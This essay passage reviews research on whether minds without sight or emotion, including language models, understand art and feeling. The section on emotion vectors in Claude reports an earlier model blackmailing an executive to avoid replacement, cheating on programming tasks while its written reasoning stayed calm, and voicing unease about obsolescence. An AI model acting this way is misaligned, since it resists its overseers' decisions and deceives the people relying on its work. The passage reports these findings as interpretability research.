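Learning visual words from language alone seems to take longer than learning them with the help of sight. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 children blind from birth with 72 sighted children who had vocabularies of the same size. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see", though some children under two do use words for things they cannot perceive. The difference has largely gone by adulthood. Campbell and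 colleagues note that blind adults judge the similarities among words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost exactly as sighted adults do. Their brains also respond to "rainbow" differently than to either "freedom", which nobody can see, or "rain", which they can feel, so they don't seem to treat a rainbow as just another abstract idea.

### Feeling blue

None of this concerns feelings, and the companion has trouble with emotional words like "heartbreaking" rather than colour words like "yellow". Two experiments are more relevant because they test the emotional and bodily associations of colours.

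About 8 per cent of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness, which makes them confuse certain colours, such as red and brown. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021) compared 64 of these men with 66 who had ordinary colour vision. Each man considered 12 colours, either as printed words or as patches on a screen, and picked any of 20 emotions he associated with each. The two groups' choices were very similar, with correlations of 0.82 for the words and 0.80 for the patches. Men with severe and mild colour blindness did not differ in their choices.

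This suggests that people can link colours with emotions through language and custom, as English speakers do when they say they feel blue. Sight may also contribute, since colour-blind men can still see blue and yellow, and light and dark. Jonauskaite and colleagues also found that men with ordinary colour vision responded more consistently across a colour and its name than colour-blind men did.

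Research on colour blindness helps separate what people learn from language from what they learn by seeing. When colour-blind people arrange the names of colours by similarity, they use the same three dimensions as everyone else: light to dark, blue to yellow, and red to green. When they arrange actual patches of colour, the red-to-green dimension collapses. They know that red and green are opposites from language rather than from sight.

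People with no memory of colour provide a stricter test. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked 46 such people, all totally blind since before the age of three, and 46 sighted people whether red is heavier than yellow. The published statistics imply that 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind ones chose red. Guessing would have given about 23 in each group.

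The blind participants must have learned to associate red with heaviness from language, since they had no other access to colour. Sighted people chose red more often, which suggests that seeing colour strengthens the association. But participants answered only one question, with two possible answers, and the experiment could not show whether the blind participants had any sense of red as heavy or had only learned how people use the word.

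### People who don't enjoy music

Musical anhedonia, the inability to get pleasure from music, is a closer comparison to an intelligence without emotions. People with specific musical anhedonia still enjoy other things and have no trouble hearing melody or rhythm. Researchers usually identify them with the Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire, which covers several rewards of music, such as its effects on mood and the urge to dance.

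*Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero et al., 2014) compared three groups of ten healthy people whose scores for pleasure from music were low, average or high. None was depressed or generally unable to feel pleasure. Participants rated how much they enjoyed pleasant music while the researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, and they also played a game for money. The low scorers reported less pleasure from the music and showed no physical response to it, but they responded normally to the money. When 26 of the 30 participants returned a year later, the results were much the same.

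These people could still recognise emotion in music. *Musical anhedonia* (Bernardini, Scarponi and colleagues, 2020), a review of 12 studies, reports that the 2014 experiment tested this, and that the groups' differences in pleasure did not come from differences in recognising emotions. With only ten people in each group, the test could have missed a modest weakness, and such tests usually offer a short list of broad answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that someone with musical anhedonia can distinguish heartbreaking music from sentimental music as well as anyone else.

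Even so, the finding is relevant to how the Mafa recognised happy and sad music, and to Jenefer Robinson's view that listeners rely partly on their own bodily reactions. If people whose heart rate and sweating don't respond to music can still recognise sad music, then cues such as tempo must often be enough. Robinson could reply that the researchers measured responses to pleasant music, so a sad piece might still cause a slight sadness that brings no pleasure. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but its result is harder to explain with her theory than with Kivy's.

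Some people stop enjoying music after a stroke or another brain injury, and their cases vary more. Bernardini and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man who no longer felt any emotion when listening to music and found it dull and lacking in freshness. He performed normally on tests of musical perception, including the perception of emotion. A 43-year-old man with a similar loss did very badly at recognising musical emotion, but he also had amusia, an impairment in perceiving music. A professional chorus conductor also felt nothing, and had trouble following the inner voices of his choir. The first case shows that someone can still recognise emotion in music without feeling it. Because the other two men also had trouble perceiving the music, their cases don't show that recognition depends on feeling.

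Brain scans suggest where the lifelong form of musical anhedonia comes from. In *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia*, Martínez-Molina, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2016) scanned three groups of 15 people with low, average and high sensitivity to music while they listened to music and played a gambling game. Music produced less activity in the low group's nucleus accumbens, but gambling produced a normal amount. Activity in the right auditory cortex was also less closely linked with activity in the region around the nucleus accumbens in the low group, while this link was stronger than average in the high group.

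*Understanding individual differences to specific rewards through music*, a 2025 review led by Ernest Mas-Herrero and Josep Marco-Pallarés, builds on these results. It argues that how much someone enjoys a thing depends on how well the brain's reward system works in general and how well that system communicates with the part of the brain that perceives the thing. In a press release reprinted by Neuroscience News, Marco-Pallarés attributes musical anhedonia to "disconnectivity between the reward circuit and the auditory network". If this is right, people might also have a specific deficit in enjoying food or paintings while perceiving them normally.

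Musical anhedonia doesn't seem to extend to visual art or to other sounds. Bernardini and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which 13 people with musical anhedonia looked at 56 paintings and listened to 30 emotional sounds other than music. They liked both about as much as people with average scores did, and their skin responded just as strongly.

Musical anhedonia, a lack of pleasure from music, is not always complete either. In *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged*, Romkey, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared 17 people with musical anhedonia with 17 others matched for age, sex and musical training. Everyone heard ten-second piano patterns and rated how much pleasure each gave and how much it made them want to move. The researchers expected the people with anhedonia to report less pleasure, but found no significant difference between the groups on either rating.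 They suggest that wanting to move gave the listeners with anhedonia a kind of pleasure that other features of music did not.

Small groups and very short clips make it easy to miss a difference. The label is also a problem, because researchers commonly apply it to people who score in the bottom tenth on the questionnaire and have no other explanation for their scores, and many of these people probably enjoy music a little. The man known as B.W. was a more extreme case. He scored nearly six standard deviations below the average of a comparison group and found his lack of response to music a serious social handicap, though he enjoyed visual art normally.

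### Mary, the bat and the bicycle

All these people seem to be missing something, however well they answer questions, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it is.

In his 1974 article "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Thomas Nagel argued that some facts about experience can be understood only from a point of view sufficiently like that of the creature that has it. Bats perceive the world largely by sending out cries and listening to the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but Nagel says this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He thought that studying the bat's brain from outside does not provide the necessary point of view either.

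Nagel also doubted that telling people blind from birth that red is like the sound of a trumpet would explain the color to them. But he thought the structure of perception might be easier to convey than its quality, and later experiments seem to support this. Blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and many agree that it is heavier than yellow.

Frank Jackson turned a similar thought into an argument against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts. In a 1982 article, he imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned about the world from black-and-white books and screens. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see a ripe tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something.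 If she already knew every physical fact and has now learned a new fact, then some facts are not physical.

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist with no colour vision, was a rough real-life counterpart to Mary. He wrote that his theoretical knowledge of light and of the eye's colour receptors did not help him understand the true nature of colours. His account fits Jackson's intuition, although he knew far less than Mary and, unlike her, never got to see colour.

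Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something, but argued that she gains abilities rather than a new fact. She can now remember what seeing red was like, imagine seeing it again, and recognise the experience when it recurs. Lewis compared this to other cases of knowing how to do something. A person can read everything about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one, and nobody concludes that the books left out a fact about bicycles. So Mary could have known all the facts, and physicalism could still be true.

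Some objections to this reply rest on cases in which a person has the experience or the abilities but not both. Someone looking at a shade of red on a paint chart seems to know what it is like to see it, even if a minute later she can't pick it out from its neighbours or picture it accurately. The philosopher Earl Conee describes the opposite case. His character Martha has never seen a certain shade, but she is good enough at imagining colours to picture it by blending two that she has seen. Until she does so, she has the ability to imagine the shade but doesn't seem to know what it is like to see it. Conee concludes that Mary gains acquaintance with the colour, rather than a fact or an ability, much as someone who already knows a great deal about a city becomes acquainted with it by going there.

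Others say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. She already knew that people have a certain brain state when they look at tomatoes, and now she has another way of thinking about that state. Similarly, someone can know all about Mark Twain before finding out that he is Samuel Clemens. Jackson later gave up his conclusion and became a physicalist.

### Does the evidence take sides?

The experiments fit the ability hypothesis quite well. They show that some abilities related to colour, such as guessing whether two Kanpas will match, do not require sight, while others, such as telling at a glance whether a banana is ripe, do. The same division applies to music. People with musical anhedonia can generally recognise that a piece is sad, but they can't call up the shiver that others get from it. A full list of what they can and cannot do might seem to leave nothing for a missing fact to explain.

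But this is partly a result of how psychologists work. Questionnaires and sorting tasks measure what people can do, so anything a participant lacks will show up as a missing ability. If Jackson's original argument was right, and there is a fact about red that no description conveys, a sighted participant could not write it down for the experimenter to mark. Both sides also expect the same results, because Jackson never denied that Mary could explain why tomatoes are red. The evidence therefore favours neither side, and counts only against the Lockean view that a person without the experience knows only shallow facts.

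The dispute does affect how to describe what the companion lacks. Suppose it has read everything people have written about grief. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, it may already know every truth about grief, leaving the woman no facts to add, but it cannot imagine or remember grief. If Jackson's original view was right, she knows something true about her evening that the companion does not, and she will never be able to tell it. On either view, more conversation would not let it feel what she felt.

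A person who once enjoyed music is in a different position from either of them. Bernardini and colleagues quote a young amateur guitarist who stopped enjoying music after a brain haemorrhage and said that it was now flat, "no longer 3-dimensional". He could describe the loss because he remembered the pleasure. A drug can cause a milder, temporary loss. When 15 healthy people took naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, they got less pleasure from music that they normally enjoyed. They could compare listening with and without the drug. Someone with lifelong musical anhedonia cannot make such a comparison.

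### One missing pleasure among many

Someone with lifelong musical anhedonia still knows a great deal about pleasure. When a friend says that a song gives her chills, he may think of a painting he loves or a good meal, and suppose that the song does something similar for her. Hume, who was interested in a different puzzle, imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one, and who notices a gap when someone lays out all the others in order. Hume thought the man could fill the gap from imagination. The person with musical anhedonia may be able to do something like this with pleasure, if less exactly. A philosophical Vulcan has no other pleasures from which to imagine the pleasure of music.

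The blind participants also drew on more than language. The one who said that colours grab a child's attention had never seen a colour, but she presumably knew how it feels when a sound or a smell grabs hers. Many participants said that an object such as a book has its colour because somebody chose it for its looks. They can understand that choice because they have preferences too, perhaps for one fabric or voice over another. The companion would never have liked anything, so it would need an explanation of liking before this account of colour could help it in the same way.

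Language, however, may be an advantage that a machine shares with blind people. Blind children hear much the same talk as sighted children, including the visual words, and they have years in which to ask questions. A language model has read far more than any of them will ever hear, and is less likely to be wrong about facts such as the colour of bananas. An extraterrestrial would have had neither the upbringing nor the reading. It would be like a blind person in a world where nobody had ever mentioned colour, who might not suspect that there was anything to ask about.

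People who lack a whole class of emotions would be a better comparison than people who cannot see colour or who lack one pleasure. Psychopathy is the usual example, but psychopaths still enjoy and want things, and the research on them is mostly about moral judgement. Severe depression can take away nearly all pleasure, but most people who have it remember enjoying things before they became ill. In both groups, people who say that music does not move them can compare that with some other feeling, past or present.

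## Do today's language models have emotions, and do they judge art as people do?

Language models may come closer to a non-emotional intelligence than any human patient does. If they feel nothing now, they have presumably never felt anything, so they have no earlier pleasure to remember, unlike the guitarist who stopped enjoying music. People can also question them at length about art, which is impossible with a philosophical Vulcan. But at least one model contains something that works a little like emotion.

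### Emotion patterns inside Claude

The most detailed evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of these emotions. It wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers that changes with every word.

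Suppose the list had only two numbers and there were only three emotions. Sad stories produce average activity of (2, 7), happy stories (8, 4) and angry stories (5, 1), so the overall average is (5, 4). Subtracting that from the sad average gives the "sad" vector, (−3, 3), which is the direction in which sad stories differ from the rest. A new passage that produces (3, 6) differs from the overall average by (−2, 2), which points in the same direction. The researchers also removed from each vector the most prominent patterns in emotionally neutral text.

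The vectors seemed to respond to a text's meaning as well as its vocabulary. In one test, a user tells Claude how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they have taken. Only the dose changes between versions, and as it rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less so. As a set, the vectors also resemble the psychologists' scales. The main dimension along which they differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

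That resemblance is less impressive than it sounds. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the story test with a much cruder method, using stories that another model had written to similar instructions. The method gives each word a fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and represents a story as the average of these lists, ignoring word order. It identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. The stories never named the emotion, but stories about grief share a lot of other vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues had themselves expected simple word-based methods to find a similar structure.

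So an emotion pattern in a model is weak evidence that the model has anything like an emotion. Word averages can't explain the Tylenol result, though, because the wording hardly changes. They also don't explain what happens when someone deliberately strengthens a pattern.

### Turning an emotion up

In a method called steering, researchers add some of a vector to the model's activity while it is running. In the two-number example, adding half of the sad vector to the average activity of (5, 4) would move it to (3.5, 5.5).

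Sofroniew and colleagues first tested this on Claude's preferences. They asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into spreadsheets 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise means Claude would choose the activity about 77 per cent of the time over one it had previously liked equally.

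Steering also changed what the model did. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the released version rarely resorts to blackmail. On programming tasks that Claude could not complete honestly, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when steered strongly towards it.

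These patterns are functional emotions on the broad definition, which the researchers use themselves. It is less clear whether they meet Goldenberg and Gross's stricter conditions. The Tylenol test is some evidence that the vectors respond to context. The best evidence that they reorganise the model's processing is probably that strong steering towards anger disrupted its planning, so that the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so a vector's effect does not depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. But the researchers imposed these states, and a pattern that arises by itself may not reorganise the model's processing as much.

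The opposite test is to remove the emotion patterns. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did this with two small Qwen models that had to say whether a text was positive or negative. A simple classifier given only the models' scores on eight emotion vectors sorted tweets with about 90 per cent accuracy, so the vectors contained most of the necessary information. But removing the emotion patterns lowered accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 points more in one model, and 1.1 in the other, than removing random patterns of matching size. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in each model, which could be chance. These models seem able to tell whether a critic liked a film without relying much on the emotion patterns in particular. Claude is far more capable and might rely on them more.

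When steered with the "desperate" vector, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A detached tone in a model's discussion of the Schubert is therefore poor evidence that no emotion pattern is affecting what it writes.

### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels anything, and some of their results make the emotion vectors look quite unlike human emotions. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, of people in stories and of the assistant that Claude plays. If Claude writes about a grieving widow, the "grief-stricken" vector may be active because of her grief, and nobody would conclude that the computer is grieving. The assistant might be another character whose emotions Claude represents without feeling them.

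Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. The comparison shows why the patterns shouldn't be dismissed as mere role-play, since they can affect what the model does. If an assistant sends a blackmail email, the email has been sent even if the desperation behind it belongs to a character. The comparison is less helpful on whether the model feels anything, because a method actor can draw on his own grief and the model may have none.

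Human emotions also last. A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Claude's vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers also looked for a pattern that tracked a character's mood throughout a conversation and found nothing convincing, though they may have missed it. The difference could matter for music, because the woman at the concert is still shaken by the violent middle section of the slow movement when the opening melody returns. A language model can still use that section when it processes the ending, so it may make the same remarks about the ending as she does without anything like a mood persisting in between.

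A model's reports about its own feelings also depend on how its developers trained it. The researchers asked Claude how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it. Before it was trained as an assistant, it answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down. After that training, it said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The training also generally made the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "playful" and "exuberant" ones less active. This may have given Claude something like the temperament that Hume thought guides a reader's choice of favourite author, so Anthropic's decisions may partly explain any preference Claude has for sombre music over cheerful music.

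None of this settles whether language models have feelings. When the "blissful" vector makes an activity more attractive, it might be a kind of pleasure, or it might just help the model predict what a blissful character would choose. Both explanations fit the steering results, so language models aren't a confirmed example of minds without feelings. They can still show how closely a system that learned mainly from human records matches human responses.

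### Beautiful photographs

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, made one of the fullest comparisons of people and models. They used responses from 511 people, who each saw 18 of 347 photographs. People rated each photograph's beauty from 1 to 9, chose their three strongest emotions from a list of 32, and marked on a picture of a body where they felt something. The researchers put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading models in June 2025.

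The models' average beauty ratings rose almost one for one with people's, but were about 1.3 points higher. Individual people also differed more from one another than from the models. As with the Viennese women's ratings of paintings, a model can achieve this without information about anyone's individual taste, just by staying near the average rating. Suppose three people give a photograph 3, 5 and 7. Their ratings differ from one another by 2, 2 and 4 points, or about 2.7 on average. A model's rating of 6 differs from theirs by 3, 1 and 1 points, or about 1.7 on average, even though it is a point above their average.

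Their own average of 5 would be closer still, about 1.3 points away. In Abe and colleagues' data too, the average human rating was closest to an individual's ratings, followed by the models' ratings and then those of other individuals. The researchers hadn't asked the models to imitate any particular person, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn one person's taste.

People and models mostly associated beauty with the same emotions. Both gave higher beauty ratings to photographs they associated with admiration, joy and satisfaction, and lower ratings to those they associated with disgust, anxiety and disappointment. Awe and sympathy were exceptions. The models strongly associated awe with beauty, but people showed no reliable link between the two. Abe and colleagues suggest that people associate awe with fear, whereas the models may have learned the connection that writers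 on aesthetics often make between awe and beauty. If so, the models had learned what people say about beauty in general better than how people respond to a particular photograph. People found photographs that aroused sympathy less beautiful, but the models showed either no such link or the opposite one.

The largest differences between people and the models were in bodily sensations. In people, beauty was associated with stronger sensations in the upper abdomen, but not reliably with sensations in any other region. The models showed no such pattern, and several associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. Arousal was associated with sensations in the lower abdomen in people, but often with sensations all over the body in the models.

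Abe and colleagues think that people describe their inner sensations too poorly and inconsistently for a model to learn them from text. This would fit the data, but so would two other explanations. People clicked on a picture, while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts, so the two groups didn't do quite the same task. Training may also have discouraged the models from answering as if they had bodies. Anthropic's published principles for Claude have included an instruction to prefer responses that don't imply having a body. Asking the models where most people feel beauty would help to show whether they lack knowledge of human bodies or were trained not to claim to have one.

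### Emotional words and bodily words

Models do better still when they rate emotions directly. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave several models words and images that large groups of people had already rated. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal, the hardest scale for the models overall. Ratings from twenty runs of the same model also varied less than people's ratings did. A model can therefore predict the typical response well but understate how much responses vary, which is a drawback when studying art because people disagree about it so much.

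The results for the senses are more uneven. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, compared ratings of 4,442 words by people and by two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 had also learned from images. The table shows the correlations between each model's average ratings and people's.

| What they rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
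|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the thing is | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much it involves the feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. Learning from images may have caused this, but OpenAI had published little about how else the two models differed. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the general contrast. According to PolyU, the Hong Kong university that led the work, the team also tested two Google models. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with much simpler methods. It used statistics on how Chinese words occur in text to predict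 how strongly people associate them with each sense and with movements of each part of the body. The average correlation was 0.62, and the predictions were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

Language models have no obvious feelings, yet they do better at judging whether things are good or bad than at judging whether they involve the feet. This may be because people constantly write about what is good or bad but seldom mention which limbs an activity involves, just as they seldom mention that polar bears are white. Emotional vocabulary may therefore be one of the easier parts of human life to learn from text.

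These ratings also suggest that language models capture some information about interoception. In a single run, GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience a thing through sensations inside the body matched individual people's ratings about as well as those people's ratings matched one another. GPT-4 would therefore probably rate grief as involving such sensations more than arithmetic does. The models in the photograph experiment had the harder task of connecting particular sensations with particular images. A person might similarly know that music gives people chills without knowing which bar will cause them.

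### What comes to mind

A rating scale labelled "emotion" prompts a model to address emotion. People don't use such scales in ordinary conversation, so it is also useful to know what a model mentions without one.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models the instructions from an earlier experiment with people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, each model had to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. For "art", someone might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations.

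They then checked whether people and models gave a given category of answer more often for the same words. Suppose 60 per cent of people's answers for "grief" concern internal states, compared with 30 per cent for "justice" and 10 per cent for "theory". A model with figures of 10, 30 and 60 per cent would mention internal states as often as people overall, but its correlation with people would be about −0.97 because the figures for "grief" and "theory" are swapped. A model that ranked the words in the same order as people could score close to 1.

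The best of the 21 models reached an average correlation of 0.37, whereas two separate groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer answers about emotions and internal states. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best model reached 0.33, against 0.91 for people. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Another model sorted the answers, which might have distorted the results, but the figures barely changed when humans sorted a sample instead.

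The same models did much better when the researchers named the dimensions. The models rated how closely they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality, colour and sound. The best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did score higher on this task.

The contrast suggests that the models know a good deal about the role of emotion in human concepts but don't draw on emotion as people do when nobody mentions it. Chlapanis and colleagues found support for this inside two small Gemma models, where some patterns of activity tracked people's ratings of emotional and other content. When they strengthened a pattern connected with internal states in one of the models, that model gave more answers about internal states. The blind people who could name the colours of fruit but didn't use colour to sort it had a similar gap between knowing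 and using. If the woman asked a model with this gap whether the slow movement is heartbreaking, it would agree, but if it chose the topic itself, it might talk about string quintets and Vienna.

The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 could have other explanations. Developers train assistants to give clear, informative answers, so a model may have learned to respond to "justice" with something close to a dictionary entry. In that case, the experiment measured a habit that different training might change. The 0.97 is also a figure for groups, whose averages smooth out individual oddities, and one person's four answers would match other people's much less closely. Still, the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

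Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that larger models or more text will close the gap, because learning to predict text naturally encourages verbal associations. Their forecast is reasonable given the models they tested, but it is risky because models have improved quickly on many other tasks after researchers found a weakness and trained them to overcome it. A developer could presumably train a model to mention feelings more often, and if it did so for the right words, the correlation would rise. It would then be hard to tell whether the model thought about art more like a person or only talked about it more like one.

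### Videos and music

A model that can see or hear can draw on more than words. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model given 2,180 emotional videos with one given only written descriptions of them. Each model picked the odd one out from sets of three, millions of times. The researchers used these choices to work out which videos each model treated as similar, then compared the results with brain scans of five people who had watched the same videos.

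The model that was given the videos matched the brain activity better than the one given written descriptions of them. It also did better than a map based on people's emotion ratings, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that rating scales distort what people feel. That may be true, but the researchers had calculated the human odd-one-out choices from earlier ratings, because people couldn't make the millions of choices needed. Some of the model's advantage was also in parts of the brain that process vision, so the match may partly reflect what the videos showed, such as cars and kittens, rather than what people felt about them.

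Researchers have done less of this work with music. As of October 2026, *Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) still says that little research has explored how well language models can judge valence and arousal from musical audio without examples to learn from. Its researchers first tested two models, including GPT-5, on 60 Western pop songs. They then tried to improve the valence predictions by giving models examples of other songs with people's ratings.

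Specialised audio programs can already predict well how pleasant and how lively people will find a passage of music. *Sectional Structure and Emotional Dynamics in Chinese Pop Songs* (2026) uses two that learned from people's ratings of recorded music. On excerpts they had not learned from, their predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for valence (pleasantness) and 0.86 for arousal (liveliness). These programs don't hold conversations or give reasons, so their success is in prediction, not inference. But they show that a fairly simple system can learn to make these predictions from the sound alone.

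Arousal was slightly easier than valence for these programs, but harder for GPT-4o with words and images. One possible reason is that the energy of a piece is largely present in its loudness and speed, while whether listeners find it pleasant depends more on what they are used to. Writers more often say whether something is good or bad than how worked up it makes them. A companion that had both read about music and heard it could use each source to partly make up for the other's weaknesses.

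Some systems also compose music to express an emotion. In *AImoclips* (2025), people rated clips that several music generators had produced from emotion words. Every system's clips tended to sound more neutral than the words they were based on. Clips from the commercial services Suno and Udio also sounded more pleasant than intended, while those from open-source systems sounded less pleasant. It isn't clear that a machine's lack of feeling makes the clips more neutral, because a short clip by a human composer might also sound milder than the word it was meant to express.

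None of these music tests goes much beyond valence, arousal and broad emotion words. The woman and a human friend would more likely disagree about whether a piece is heartbreaking or sentimental, and two pieces with the same valence and arousal can differ in that respect.

### The trouble with learning from people

All these systems learned from books, reviews and conversations, or from ratings that people gave to recordings. Their success shows how much a machine can learn about people's emotions from such material, but not what a mind would make of music if it had never encountered anyone's account of feeling.

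The results still count against the claim that a system has to feel to predict how people will feel. The cruder systems provide better evidence than Claude does. Nobody can yet rule out that Claude predicts emotional responses well because it has emotions of some kind, but hardly anyone would attribute emotions to an average of word lists, which picked the right emotion out of 12 nearly half the time, or to a program that converts recorded sound into two numbers.

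To learn what a mind could work out without testimony, researchers would have to keep emotional language out of its training. Two of the experiments above come close, but neither kept emotional language out of training. Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym from a large set of online comments. The accuracy of the word averages fell only from about 80 to about 79, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection scores 100. But this changed only the comments in the test. The word lists still came from ordinary text, which is full of emotion. Khan and colleagues removed emotion patterns from models that had already learned from such text.

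The small drop Barenholtz found suggests that deleting words like "sad" from the training text would accomplish little. A model would still read that widows wear black, speak quietly and stop answering letters, and could form a fairly good idea of grief without a name for it. A stricter experiment would also have to exclude most novels, letters, reviews and advertisements. The remaining text might be so limited that the model failed for other reasons, such as never having learned ordinary conversation. Researchers would therefore need to compare it with a second model, trained with an equal amount of text on other subjects removed, to see which failures came from the missing emotion.

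They could then play both models unfamiliar music and explain to the first one, a little at a time, that people have states that are good or bad for them and that music can cause these states. They could measure how much explanation the first model needed before it could sort new pieces as well as the second. If a few pages were enough, a mind that had never heard of feelings could catch up quickly once it met people willing to describe them. If it needed millions of examples, today's models would owe most of their apparent understanding of music to the amount that people have written about it.

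## Can two minds understand each other if they value different things?

The model in that experiment would already have learned a lot of English before anyone told it about feelings, whereas an extraterrestrial would know none. Philosophers have asked how two speakers without a shared language could begin to understand each other.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist living among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". Once she has worked out which sounds mean yes and no, she can test her guess by asking "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and when one isn't. Quine called this radical translation, and he thought it could never single out one correct dictionary. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts and a brief stage of its life. "Gavagai" might refer to any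 of these, and with enough adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary, each guess would fit everything the speakers do.

The linguist does have one rule to go by, which philosophers call the principle of charity: if her dictionary makes people seem to say absurd things, the dictionary is more likely to be wrong than the people are. Donald Davidson made this principle central to his account of meaning. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter can't work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his words mean. Davidson's solution is to assume at the start that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. If the speaker accepts a sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, the interpreter can suppose it means that it is raining.

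Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an everyday example of interpretation. Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by, and your friend admires "that handsome yawl". If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to use the word "yawl" differently from you than to have misjudged the position of the mast. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this and therefore requires charity, because to understand others at all, "we must count them right in most matters".

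The woman at the concert could treat her companion the same way. If it called a cheerful polka heartbreaking, she would have to decide whether it had misheard the polka or used "heartbreaking" for something else, such as any piece with a plucked cello. If it used the word for the same passages as she does and gave the same reasons, Davidson's method would give her no reason to think it meant something different.

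### A language nobody could translate

Some writers have thought that two minds might divide up the world so differently that neither could translate the other. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought something like this about speakers of Hopi and English, but the philosopher Donald Davidson points out that Whorf used English to explain what the Hopi sentences meant.

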